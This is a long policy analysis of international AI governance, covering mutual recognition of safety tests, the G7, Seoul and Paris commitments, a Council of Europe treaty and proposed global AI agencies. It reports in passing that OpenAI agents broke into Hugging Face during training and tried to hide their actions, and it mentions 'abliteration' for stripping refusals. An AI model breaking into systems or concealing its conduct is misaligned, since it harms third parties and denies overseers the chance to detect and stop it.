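If governments accepted each other's test results, a developer would not have to give the same model to ten institutes, and a country without a strong institute could use another country's findings. Governments already do this for chemicals. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have had to accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and quality rules. Government inspectors check the laboratories. The Network has guidance on test methods, but it has no equivalent inspections and no duty for members to accept each other's results.

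The members would first need a fixed procedure for each important test. It would specify the version of the model, whether its safeguards are on, the tasks, the number of attempts and the method of scoring. To show that the procedure works, they would then need to agree on how far apart results may be and have several institutes test the same model without seeing each other's scores. The closest they have come to this is the second exercise, in which Japan and Australia each repeated Singapore's test in one language.

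Secrecy is a harder problem. A government that relies on a foreign result will want to see the tasks and the records of what the model did, but Canada's institute would withhold these details in tests for biological weapons or hacking. Close intelligence partners such as Britain and the United States could probably share them in confidence, but Kenya might have to take the result on trust. A country without access to a model, as Britain was when Mythos 5.1 launched, must accept the American result or do without one.

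Testing is voluntary in most member countries, so there is usually no domestic requirement that a foreign test result could satisfy. The EU could change its rules to recognise tests by other members, but elsewhere officials would decide informally whether to accept them.

The members would find it easier to accept each other's warnings about a model than each other's assurances that it is safe. If an institute reports that a model completed a simulated cyberattack, another government can check the record, and one genuine success is enough to show that the model can do it. A reported failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may have given the model too few attempts or poor tools. The members could begin by agreeing to act on each other's warnings, while still doing their own tests before they call a model safe.

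## What have governments and companies promised each other outside the UN?

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have made four main sets of promises outside the UN. Three apply directly to companies but are voluntary. The fourth, a Council of Europe treaty, can create legal duties, but only for the governments that join it.

### The G7's Hiroshima code

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, began its Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. On 30 October 2023, G7 leaders published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions include testing models before release, watching for misuse afterwards, reporting publicly on what a model can and cannot do, protecting model weights from theft, and labelling AI-generated content.

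At first nobody could tell who was following the code. To address this, the OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them. When it analysed the first round in September 2025, 20 organisations had replied, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

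The questionnaire lets outsiders compare how companies describe their own practices, and a false answer would at least be on the record. But each company decides how much detail to give, and there is no penalty for ignoring the questionnaire.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, and four more joined later. The group was unusually broad. It included Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI, and also Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer. Each company promised to:

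1. assess the severe risks of its frontier models during development and before release;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
3. explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
4. refrain from developing or releasing a model if it could not do so;
5. publish a safety framework on all this by the Paris summit of February 2025.

The fourth promise is stronger than anything in the Paris Call, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It can also withhold commercially sensitive details. Britain and South Korea, which hosted the summit, gained no right to check.

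### Do companies keep such promises?

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published after the Seoul summit. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern the whole process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

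Almost no company quantified the risk it would accept or specified the capability at which it would pause development. The second gap is more serious, because it is hard to keep a promise to stop at an undefined threshold. The study's criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so the low scores do not mean that companies broke most of their promises. The study also graded documents, so a company with a vague framework could still have engineers who work carefully.

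*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the American government from 2023 onwards. These promises overlap heavily with the Hiroshima code. Each promise was broken into criteria, and companies got credit if their publicly disclosed behaviour met them. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

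A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep their security arrangements private, so some of the eleven may protect their weights well. The study therefore measures how well outsiders can check the promises at least as much as how well companies keep them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form others can verify. Without such disclosure, a government can't tell whether a company that publishes nothing is keeping its commitments.

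### A treaty with large exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed that day. Countries outside Europe can join, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025.

The Convention obliges its members to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. They must assess and reduce risks, give people a way to complain, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. It has three large exemptions:

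- **National security.** Members need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law. National defence is outside it altogether.
- **Research and development.** The treaty does not cover systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
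- **Private companies.** The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, a member can apply the same rules or choose "other appropriate measures".

The research exemption matters most for frontier AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during training and evaluation, before any customer could use them. A lawyer could argue that a break-in threatens privacy and so falls within the exception, but a treaty written for frontier risk would have covered such incidents explicitly.

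Members mostly monitor their own compliance. Each must have a domestic oversight body and report to a conference of all members within two years of joining. The conference can discuss the reports and make recommendations but cannot impose penalties.

The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. At the end of 2025 it had fewer than five ratifications, so it bound nobody. If the fifth ratification comes after August 2026, the treaty cannot take effect before January 2027. The Council of Europe's treaty office publishes the current number of ratifications.

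### What the Paris Call promises

French president Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers in Paris and online on 9 November 2026. According to ABC Color, the meeting continued talks that leaders and AI companies had begun at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. The meeting produced the Paris Call, and its full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories "commit" to some things and only "recognise" others.

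| Subject | What the signatories wrote | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | All commit to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. | The deadline, the tests and who is in charge |
| Results | All agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. | Who runs it and who decides what is sensitive |
| Outside testers | Developers commit to support independent evaluation where appropriate. | Who decides what is appropriate, and whether testing comes before release |
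| Shutdown | Developers commit to mechanisms that can stop any model within their control. | When a developer must use them and whether a government can order it |
| Incident alerts | All recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing information quickly. | Any duty to report |
| Liability | Governments recognise that laws must make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. | Who pays, and when the laws will change |
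| Whistleblowers | Governments commit to confidential channels and protection from retaliation. | Which office receives the reports |

The common framework is to focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. It would build on existing work, and the signatories mention that the Network could make test results easier to compare. The Network is a sensible place to start, but its members have not been able to agree on what to publish and what to keep secret. They would have to decide this for the repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. Even a modest version would help countries without their own institute, since they could at least see which tests had been run on a model.

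The promise on shutdown is the firmest of the seven and the most clearly shaped by events. It covers training and internal use as well as public release, so it would have applied to OpenAI's agents in July. But a shutdown mechanism only helps if someone notices the problem in time, and those agents tried to hide what they were doing. It also can't stop copies of open-weight models that other people already have, and several signatories, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, release such models. The developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but they promise no specific remedy.

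The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This adds little where a government has set no such standards. In the EU, developers already have to obey the AI Act. For an American developer at home, how strict the promise is depends on what American authorities choose to recognise.

The text offers less on incidents than the international reporting system that Amodei requested from the Security Council in September. The signatories only recognise the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover. Press accounts have also overstated the liability clause. ABC Color reported that policymakers committed themselves to clarifying who is responsible for large-scale damage, but in the text they only recognise the need to do so.

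### Who has signed it?

The official lists disagree. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives these signatories for 9 November:

- **Six governments:** France, Canada, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Bahrain.
- **Ten companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.
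- **Four civil society groups:** LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded; SaferAI, the group behind the study by Stelling and colleagues; AI Safety Connect; and Ifri, a French foreign policy institute.

The Dutch government's list, published the next day, names nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but omits Sakana AI and all the civil society groups. Dutch officials most likely copied the list of participants, since the nine countries are exactly France plus the eight whose leaders attended. The three extra countries could have signed overnight, because the Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, but the Dutch page dates every signature to 9 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November, hours after the Dutch page appeared.

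Macron later spoke of 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders. If he meant signatories, twelve governments and one company have joined since the first day, but he may have been including supporters who had not signed the Call. Neither the Canadian nor the Dutch list contains 18 governments, so only the six above are well-established signatories. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone are doubtful.

The British and Japanese leaders' statements about the meeting do not settle the matter. Libnanews (2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and wants to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, favoured more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. Britain's signature matters more than most because a common evaluation framework would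 benefit from the institute's experience.

Stanciuc reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris text, although US treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. xAI is on neither list. ABC Color lists the UN and the OECD among the participants but nobody from the EU, despite the AI Office's role in supervising frontier developers. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that France had not joined the Call for Control in September, though the Paris text cites that statement with approval.

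### Does it matter that the Paris Call has no teeth?

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. The text supports this, since it provides for no penalties. According to Libnanews, the French presidency's communiqué specified neither a timetable nor sanctions. The official versions of the declaration also differ on verification. The Élysée and the Dutch government list it among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version omits the word. The second commitment provides for oversight by national authorities and independent third-party evaluation, but only for compliance with safety standards that those authorities have established or recognised. The signatories name nobody to check that the common framework, the repository or the alert systems are created.

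Stanciuc also criticises the lack of shared risk limits, meaning levels of danger at which every signatory would have to stop, such as a model being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Without shared limits, two companies could get the same result on the same test and make opposite decisions about release, without either breaking its word. The company with the looser limit would also get to market first, which puts pressure on the stricter one. The Seoul commitments had the same weakness, and the findings of Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies left to choose their own limits tend to leave them vague. This is the more damaging of the two criticisms, because a government can add penalties to a clear rule later but can't penalise a company for exceeding a limit that was never defined.

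The French presidency defends the Call as the first to bring together commitments from AI companies to a coordinated international response. This claim has some merit. The Council of Europe treaty binds only states, and even they can be lenient with private developers. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the discussion in Paris, and their companies' names appear alongside those of governments under the same text.

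The phrase "for the first time" somewhat overstates what is new in the Paris document. Five of its ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere) had already signed at Seoul, where they made a stronger promise about not releasing dangerous models. Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI, which are not among the ten, also signed at Seoul, so the earlier document covers more of the frontier developers. The Paris document mainly adds shutdown during training, incident alerts, whistleblowers and a public store of results, subjects that the Seoul document covered in little detail or not at all.

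Macron treats the promises as a first step. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the beginning" of frontier AI regulation is under way, and that France will push for European rules and urge the Americans and Canadians to follow. There is a precedent in the safety frameworks that companies voluntarily promised at Seoul. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models now draws on them, and a California law of 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework. A voluntary text can give legislators a list of duties that companies have already called reasonable, which makes it awkward for companies to argue later that the duties are impossible.

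The same week, Macron described a separate charter on children, under which companies would accept the principle of an audit and certification before children could use their models. The Paris Call includes no equivalent check before the release of a model that might help with a cyberattack or a weapon. The companies' willingness to accept the principle for children's use suggests that Macron could have asked for more in the Call, although a check on a children's product threatens a much smaller part of their business. A government could go further by writing the Call's promises into its own law and making them a condition of access to its market.

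## What would a new international AI agency do?

A new agency could turn promises like those in the Paris Call into common rules and check compliance. The leaders who signed the Call for Control in September 2026 want UN members to consider creating one, but they left its design almost entirely open. Researchers have been proposing designs since at least 2020. Some of the proposed agencies would only write standards, while others would halt the most advanced AI development.

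### The request in the Call for Control

In the official text from the President of the Republic of Finland, the signatories want UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and convene states at capability thresholds.

All three tasks are open to interpretation. The standards could cover how developers test models or how governments regulate developers. An institution that "enables" verification might employ its own inspectors or only train inspectors who work for others. Before it can convene states, someone has to choose the thresholds, measure a model against them and report the result. The signatories don't say who would do this or what governments would decide when they met. They also don't specify the institution's membership, its funding or whether its founding document should be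 a treaty.

The vague wording probably attracted more signatures. A leader such as Støre, who wants something like the IAEA, could sign alongside one who wants a modest secretariat. The wording about existing mechanisms also lets a government argue later that the Scientific Panel and the Network are enough.

Press counts of the signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission, while IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* refers to Finland, Norway and more than 20 others. The official list of 21 September has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed:

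- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, Kazakhstan and Singapore
- **Middle East:** Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, all represented by their foreign ministers
- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **North America:** Canada

The Call remains open to other leaders, so the number of signatories may have grown. Stanciuc noted on 22 September that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Without the United States and China, the signatories have few major developers of their own to regulate. They are stronger in testing, since five of the Network's ten members have signed. Britain may not oppose the Call, because Burnham said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

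In the IPS Journal article, a former chief of staff at the OECD supports the proposed agency and argues that governments can create new bodies quickly in a crisis. The International Energy Agency followed the oil shocks of the 1970s, and governments set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. But both began as small groups of mostly rich governments with a shared problem, and the Energy Agency did not include the oil exporters whose embargo had prompted it. Although these examples are good evidence that like-minded governments can move fast, they are poor evidence that rivals can do the same.

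### Four models from 2023

*International AI Institutions* (2023), by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, reviews the proposals and sorts them into seven types: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating regulation, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies, running joint research and distributing benefits. The UN now has a body for scientific consensus and a forum for political consensus, so the case for a new agency rests on the other five. The Call covers parts of several of these. Setting standards is a way to coordinate regulation, and convening states when a threshold is reached could become emergency response.

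*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) grouped similar functions into four models. Eleven people wrote the paper, including Bengio and several who worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI that would bring experts together to agree on the technology's benefits and risks. Its governing bodies would include members from many regions, and its working groups would be mostly scientists. Its main difficulty would be a shortage of research. By comparison, a recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers. The UN's Scientific Panel now does most of what they wanted the Commission to do.

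Their Advanced AI Governance Organization is the closest to the Call. It would set standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance, for which the paper describes three levels of intrusion:

1. Governments report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement.
2. The organisation examines whether each country regulates properly, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does.
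3. Inspectors visit large data centres, roughly as the IAEA visits nuclear sites.

Governments are less likely to agree to more intrusive monitoring. Ho and colleagues think that every country with a frontier developer should probably belong, but that a smaller group may have to deal with urgent risks first. Countries that join later may then resent rules they didn't help to write. The organisation would also have to keep changing the scope of its rules, because a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and widely available.

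The Frontier AI Collaborative would buy, commission or build AI systems for countries that companies neglect. It is based on Gavi, a partnership of governments, companies and foundations that negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poor countries. The Collaborative could also offer access as a reward for accepting safety rules. It might use its own models to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure, but models that can find those weaknesses can also be used to exploit them. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest that it might have to exclude governments likely to misuse the technology. They also doubt that access alone would help much in places without the education, infrastructure and local businesses to use it.

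The last model, an AI Safety Project, is a joint laboratory for research on making AI safe. Several related but more ambitious proposals are discussed below. The four models can be combined, and the most promising pair is the Governance Organization and the Collaborative, because the Collaborative gives countries a reason to accept the duties that the Governance Organization imposes.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

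Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, worked out how a standards body could put pressure on governments without an army of inspectors. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, not companies or models. It would work as follows:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for how countries regulate frontier AI.
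2. A government writes the standards into its law and sets up a regulator to supervise developers.
3. The organisation audits the country's laws and regulator, and certifies the country if they are good enough.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods that contain, or rely on, AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell them specialised chips.
5. After a transition period, a country has to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate.

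The final step solves a common problem with sanctions, which is that each government normally hopes others will bear the cost of imposing them. Under this scheme, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own access to the certified market.

Suppose a company sells hospital software built on a model from its home country, which has no AI regulator. Hospitals in certified countries would have to stop buying the software, so the company would have a strong reason to lobby its government for regulation. The government could then apply for certification without admitting foreign inspectors to any laboratory, because only domestic officials would deal with the companies. This is one of the scheme's best features, since governments of countries with frontier developers fear that foreign inspectors would steal secrets.

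The board would include frontier and non-frontier states, technical experts and civil society. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them instead of building a full regulator. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure within six months of a summit and to settle the standards later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that the organisation could be part of the UN, an independent intergovernmental body or a non-governmental one.

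Trade restrictions of this kind have worked before. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it, and every UN member eventually joined. But the AI bans would be much easier to apply to direct sales of AI models than to everything that AI has helped to make. A customs officer can test a cylinder for a banned refrigerant but can't tell by inspecting a car whether its engineers used an uncertified model to write the software. The bans would also do little until the certified group was large, because a few small countries that stopped buying American AI would mostly harm themselves.

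The scheme excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues expected serious risks to arise first in the private sector and thought that civilian rules could be a trial run for military ones. The exclusion was a reasonable way to get governments to negotiate, but a government could use it to remove its most dangerous project from the scheme by taking direct control of it.

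### What aviation can and cannot teach

Certification borrows from ICAO, FATF and the International Maritime Organization, which does a similar job to ICAO's for shipping. ICAO writes standards and audits national aviation authorities, but it does not issue certificates to countries or ground aircraft. Governments decide how to respond to the audit results. The United States and the EU, for example, restrict airlines from countries whose safety oversight they consider inadequate. FATF has no founding treaty. Its members review each other's laws and publish lists of countries with weak controls, and banks then treat those countries with more caution.

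Aviation also shows how a system of trusted national regulators can fail. In 2017 the American regulator approved Boeing's 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own staff, and regulators elsewhere largely relied on that approval. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, and China grounded the model before the United States did. An audit of the American system would have found competent staff and detailed laws. An AI agency would face a greater danger of this kind, because developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. The agency would therefore need to examine national regulators' rules and some of their decisions about individual models.

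Accident investigation may be the most useful part of the aviation model. Under ICAO's rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the inquiry, and the country where it was designed may take part. No similar rule covers an AI agent that breaks into computers abroad. Under such a rule, if an agent attacked a Barbadian bank, Barbados would have the right to investigate with help from the developer's government.

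*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) praises the aviation and maritime organisations for combining standards, oversight, investigation and audits, but concludes that AI governance can't simply copy existing institutions. The pace of change in AI supports this conclusion, since a frontier model may have a successor within months. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a regulator has time to learn its faults.

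### An inspectorate like the nuclear agency

An agency modelled on the IAEA would have the power to carry out its own inspections. The idea was already popular in May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the leaders of OpenAI, suggested an international authority for projects above a high threshold of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The three warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar", according to The Decoder.

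The same month, The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, asked governments to create an AI safety agency by treaty. They wanted a country or group of countries to ask the UN General Assembly to have the International Law Commission draft the treaty. The Commission, a body of legal experts that prepares texts for states to negotiate, is careful and respected but often slow. Its articles on when a state is responsible for breaking international law took more than four decades to complete.

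The IAEA has three main organs. All members meet in a General Conference once a year. A Board of Governors with 35 countries makes most of the important decisions, and a Secretariat employs the inspectors. An AI agency could copy this structure fairly easily, and a smaller board would be useful when a dangerous result required a quick decision.

The legal basis would be much harder to copy. The IAEA's statute created the agency in 1957, but its inspectors get most of their rights from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, and from the agreements that countries then signed with the agency. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to make any, and the inspectors check whether they are keeping that promise. Governments have made no comparable promise about frontier AI, so an AI inspector would have nothing to check until they agree on something specific,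 such as a limit on training compute or a duty to test for certain abilities.

The nuclear treaty also treats countries unequally. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France may keep their weapons, and they accept IAEA inspections only at sites they choose to offer. Under a literal copy for AI, nearly every country would face inspections except the United States and China, which build most frontier models. Advocates of an "IAEA for AI" must therefore want inspections without the exemptions that made them acceptable to the great powers.

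*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ramiah et al., 2026) mentions the Chemical Weapons Convention as another model for a body with inspection authority. The convention is a better precedent for AI because it bans chemical weapons for all its members, including the great powers, and because its inspectors visit private chemical plants. However, its members had a clearer starting point, since they could write a list of chemicals into the treaty.

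*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that an international regulator should eventually have binding authority to make rules, settle disputes and enforce decisions. Under its proposal, the regulator could begin as a forum for policy debate and gain these powers as support grew. The IAEA also developed gradually. The risk is that the institution never moves beyond debate.

### A joint laboratory

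CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was established by a convention that twelve governments signed in 1953. Its members pay for equipment that few of them could afford alone, and scientists from many countries use it. CERN has a council with representatives from each member state, but it has no authority over physicists elsewhere.

The AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues would follow this model. It would have engineers, large amounts of computing power and access to companies' models, and would study how to make AI reliable and harder to misuse. Governments that already take frontier risk seriously, as the British and American governments did in 2023, would start it with developers and civil society. Membership would widen later so that other countries would trust the results.

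The project would need access to models that companies regard as their most valuable property. A visiting researcher might copy the weights or learn how to build a similar system. Ho and colleagues propose dividing up information and matching each researcher's access to their task. Researchers designing tests can often use the same interface as paying customers, while those studying a model's internal workings need the weights but can often use an older model. Ho and colleagues also worry that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies building dangerous systems. Joint appointments could reduce that loss.

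A laboratory for safety research would not stop anyone else from building an unsafe model. To prevent this, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023 a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. MAGIC's members would ban all other advanced AI development, pay for a highly secure laboratory and share the benefits. Companies could still develop narrow AI.

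This idea, often called a "CERN for AI", has more in common with the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for an international authority to own or control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. CERN succeeded partly because it asked no government to give up anything important, whereas MAGIC would ask governments and companies to give up their most advanced projects. The MAGIC proposal deliberately leaves open how to persuade them. MAGIC would also concentrate a great deal of power in one laboratory, so members would have to trust its directors and each other.

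The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, puts a joint laboratory inside a larger system. A protocol to the convention would sort AI by risk. Some of the riskier work could take place only in an international laboratory, and nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safeguards existed. The protocol could provide for:

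- a council to take political decisions;
- a commission to give scientific advice;
- an agency to set standards and monitor them;
- a laboratory for joint research;
- a way of settling disputes.

A core group of countries could adopt the protocol first, though it should eventually apply to everyone. Separating the roles is sensible because the scientists who judge a model would not also have to decide whether to ban it. But five bodies would be slow to set up, and the system works only if someone can tell an extreme risk from a high one before development starts.

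### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The strictest detailed design is a draft treaty published in 2025 by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop development towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks) until that work could proceed safely. MIRI expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it too soon.

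The draft's main limit is on training compute. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and allow training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under monitoring. The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk, so the treaty would ban training new models as large as many already in use. People could keep using existing systems that were safe.

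Anyone who owns more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The limit is this low so that a secret group would need years to train a large model without exceeding it. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. Sixteen would then perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

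A compute limit alone would not work for long, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. This is its most troubling provision, because enforcing it means deciding which ideas scientists may pursue, whereas a government can count chips without reading anyone's work. But without the ban, the coalition might have to keep lowering the compute limit until it affected ordinary businesses.

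MIRI's team admits that governments lack the political will for such an agreement. Whether the plan is reasonable depends mostly on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk from continued development at 50% should accept a very burdensome treaty, while someone who puts it at one in a million should not. The Scientific Panel has not given governments a figure for this risk.

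### New proposals in 2026

Miotti, a co-author of MAGIC, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning. A prohibition is simpler to explain than an agency, but it would still need one to decide which systems count as superintelligent, preferably before they are built, and to find out whether anyone is building them.

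*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) points out that governments have managed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and says they must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban. After the Seoul summit, Robinson, a member of The Elders, had repeated the group's call for an AI safety body because the commitments made there were voluntary.

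An AI agency could be modeled on those for nuclear weapons or infectious diseases, which work quite differently. International rules require governments to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international health emergency. The organization can't send inspectors into a country against its will, but its director-general can then convene experts, declare an emergency and make recommendations. These rules are a good model for the Call's idea of convening states at capability thresholds, because they specify who must report, how quickly, and who decides that the situation is serious. Their weakness is that governments are free to ignore the recommendations.

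*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Altman and Brockman have also made a proposal. On 30 November 2026 they asked frontier developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI argues that only shared rules can keep a cautious company from being left behind, and says that its own pause in September hurt it competitively.

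The company suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If it gave every correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. If it gave each of them one in five, the score would be 5, so lower is better. More generally, for a passage of *N* tokens:

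perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th correct token. The measure is continuous and takes little compute, and models can't reach a top score on it as they can on ordinary tests. An agency could calculate it on secret texts so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is a poor measure of danger. Rewarding a model for completing tasks can make it much better at hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Tools and extra computing time can also raise its abilities without changing its perplexity. Perplexity also doesn't offer a natural comparison with people, because language models already predict the next token better than people do. It might help an agency decide when to run more tests, but it should not replace tests for cyberattacks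 or biological weapons.

The larger gap is authority. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Their 2023 proposal at least included an international authority with inspectors. The new one is closer to the Seoul commitments with a shared method of measurement added.

The Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk is a lighter option for governments. Greminger (2026) endorsed it in Geneva in July, at the launch of a report that proposes shared definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and collective responses. He argued that rivals don't need to trust each other if they fear the same thing. A shared fear may be enough for them to agree on definitions, but it is less likely to be enough for inspections, because each side also fears what the other will learn.

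### The designs side by side

| Design | Members | Main bodies | Strongest power | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Many countries, with scientists doing the work | Governing body and working groups | Publishing findings | Enough research, and distance from politics |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | At least the countries with frontier developers | Standards body, perhaps with monitors | Monitoring compliance | Agreement on the main risks |
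| Country certification | A small group, then as many countries as possible | Mixed board and auditors | Refusing a certificate, which leads members to restrict trade | Competent national regulators and a large market |
| Nuclear-style inspectorate | States that join a treaty | Conference, board and inspectors | Inspecting sites and reporting violations | A specific promise to inspect |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Governments, companies and aid organisations | Public-private partnership | Deciding who gets its technology | Money, suitable models and protection against misuse |
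| AI Safety Project | A few governments and developers at first | Research laboratory | None over outsiders | Access to companies' models |
| MAGIC | States that sign up | One secure laboratory | A monopoly on advanced AI | A worldwide ban on rival projects |
| CIGI protocol | A core group, then all countries | Council, commission, agency, laboratory and dispute settlement | Prohibiting extreme-risk AI | Agreed levels of risk |
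| MIRI treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | Technical body that tracks chips | Banning large training runs and some research | Agreement between the two leading countries |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Frontier developers | None specified | None specified | A common measure and a first limit |
| Global Compact | States that share a view of the threat | Collective response mechanisms | Coordinating a response | Shared definitions of extreme risk |

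The signatories of the Call could start a Governance Organization's standard-setting and convening work with a political agreement and a small secretariat, as FATF's founders did. They would need national laws for certification and a treaty to give inspectors a right of entry. Guterres's proposed framework could supply common standards for any of these functions, but it would not be binding.

### Is a frontier model like a bomb?

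The nuclear analogy is popular because the IAEA is a working agency with inspectors, but it fails when applied to what AI inspectors would count. Making a nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and take large, specialised plants to produce. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, as roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. Inspectors can weigh the material, seal it and check later that it is still there.

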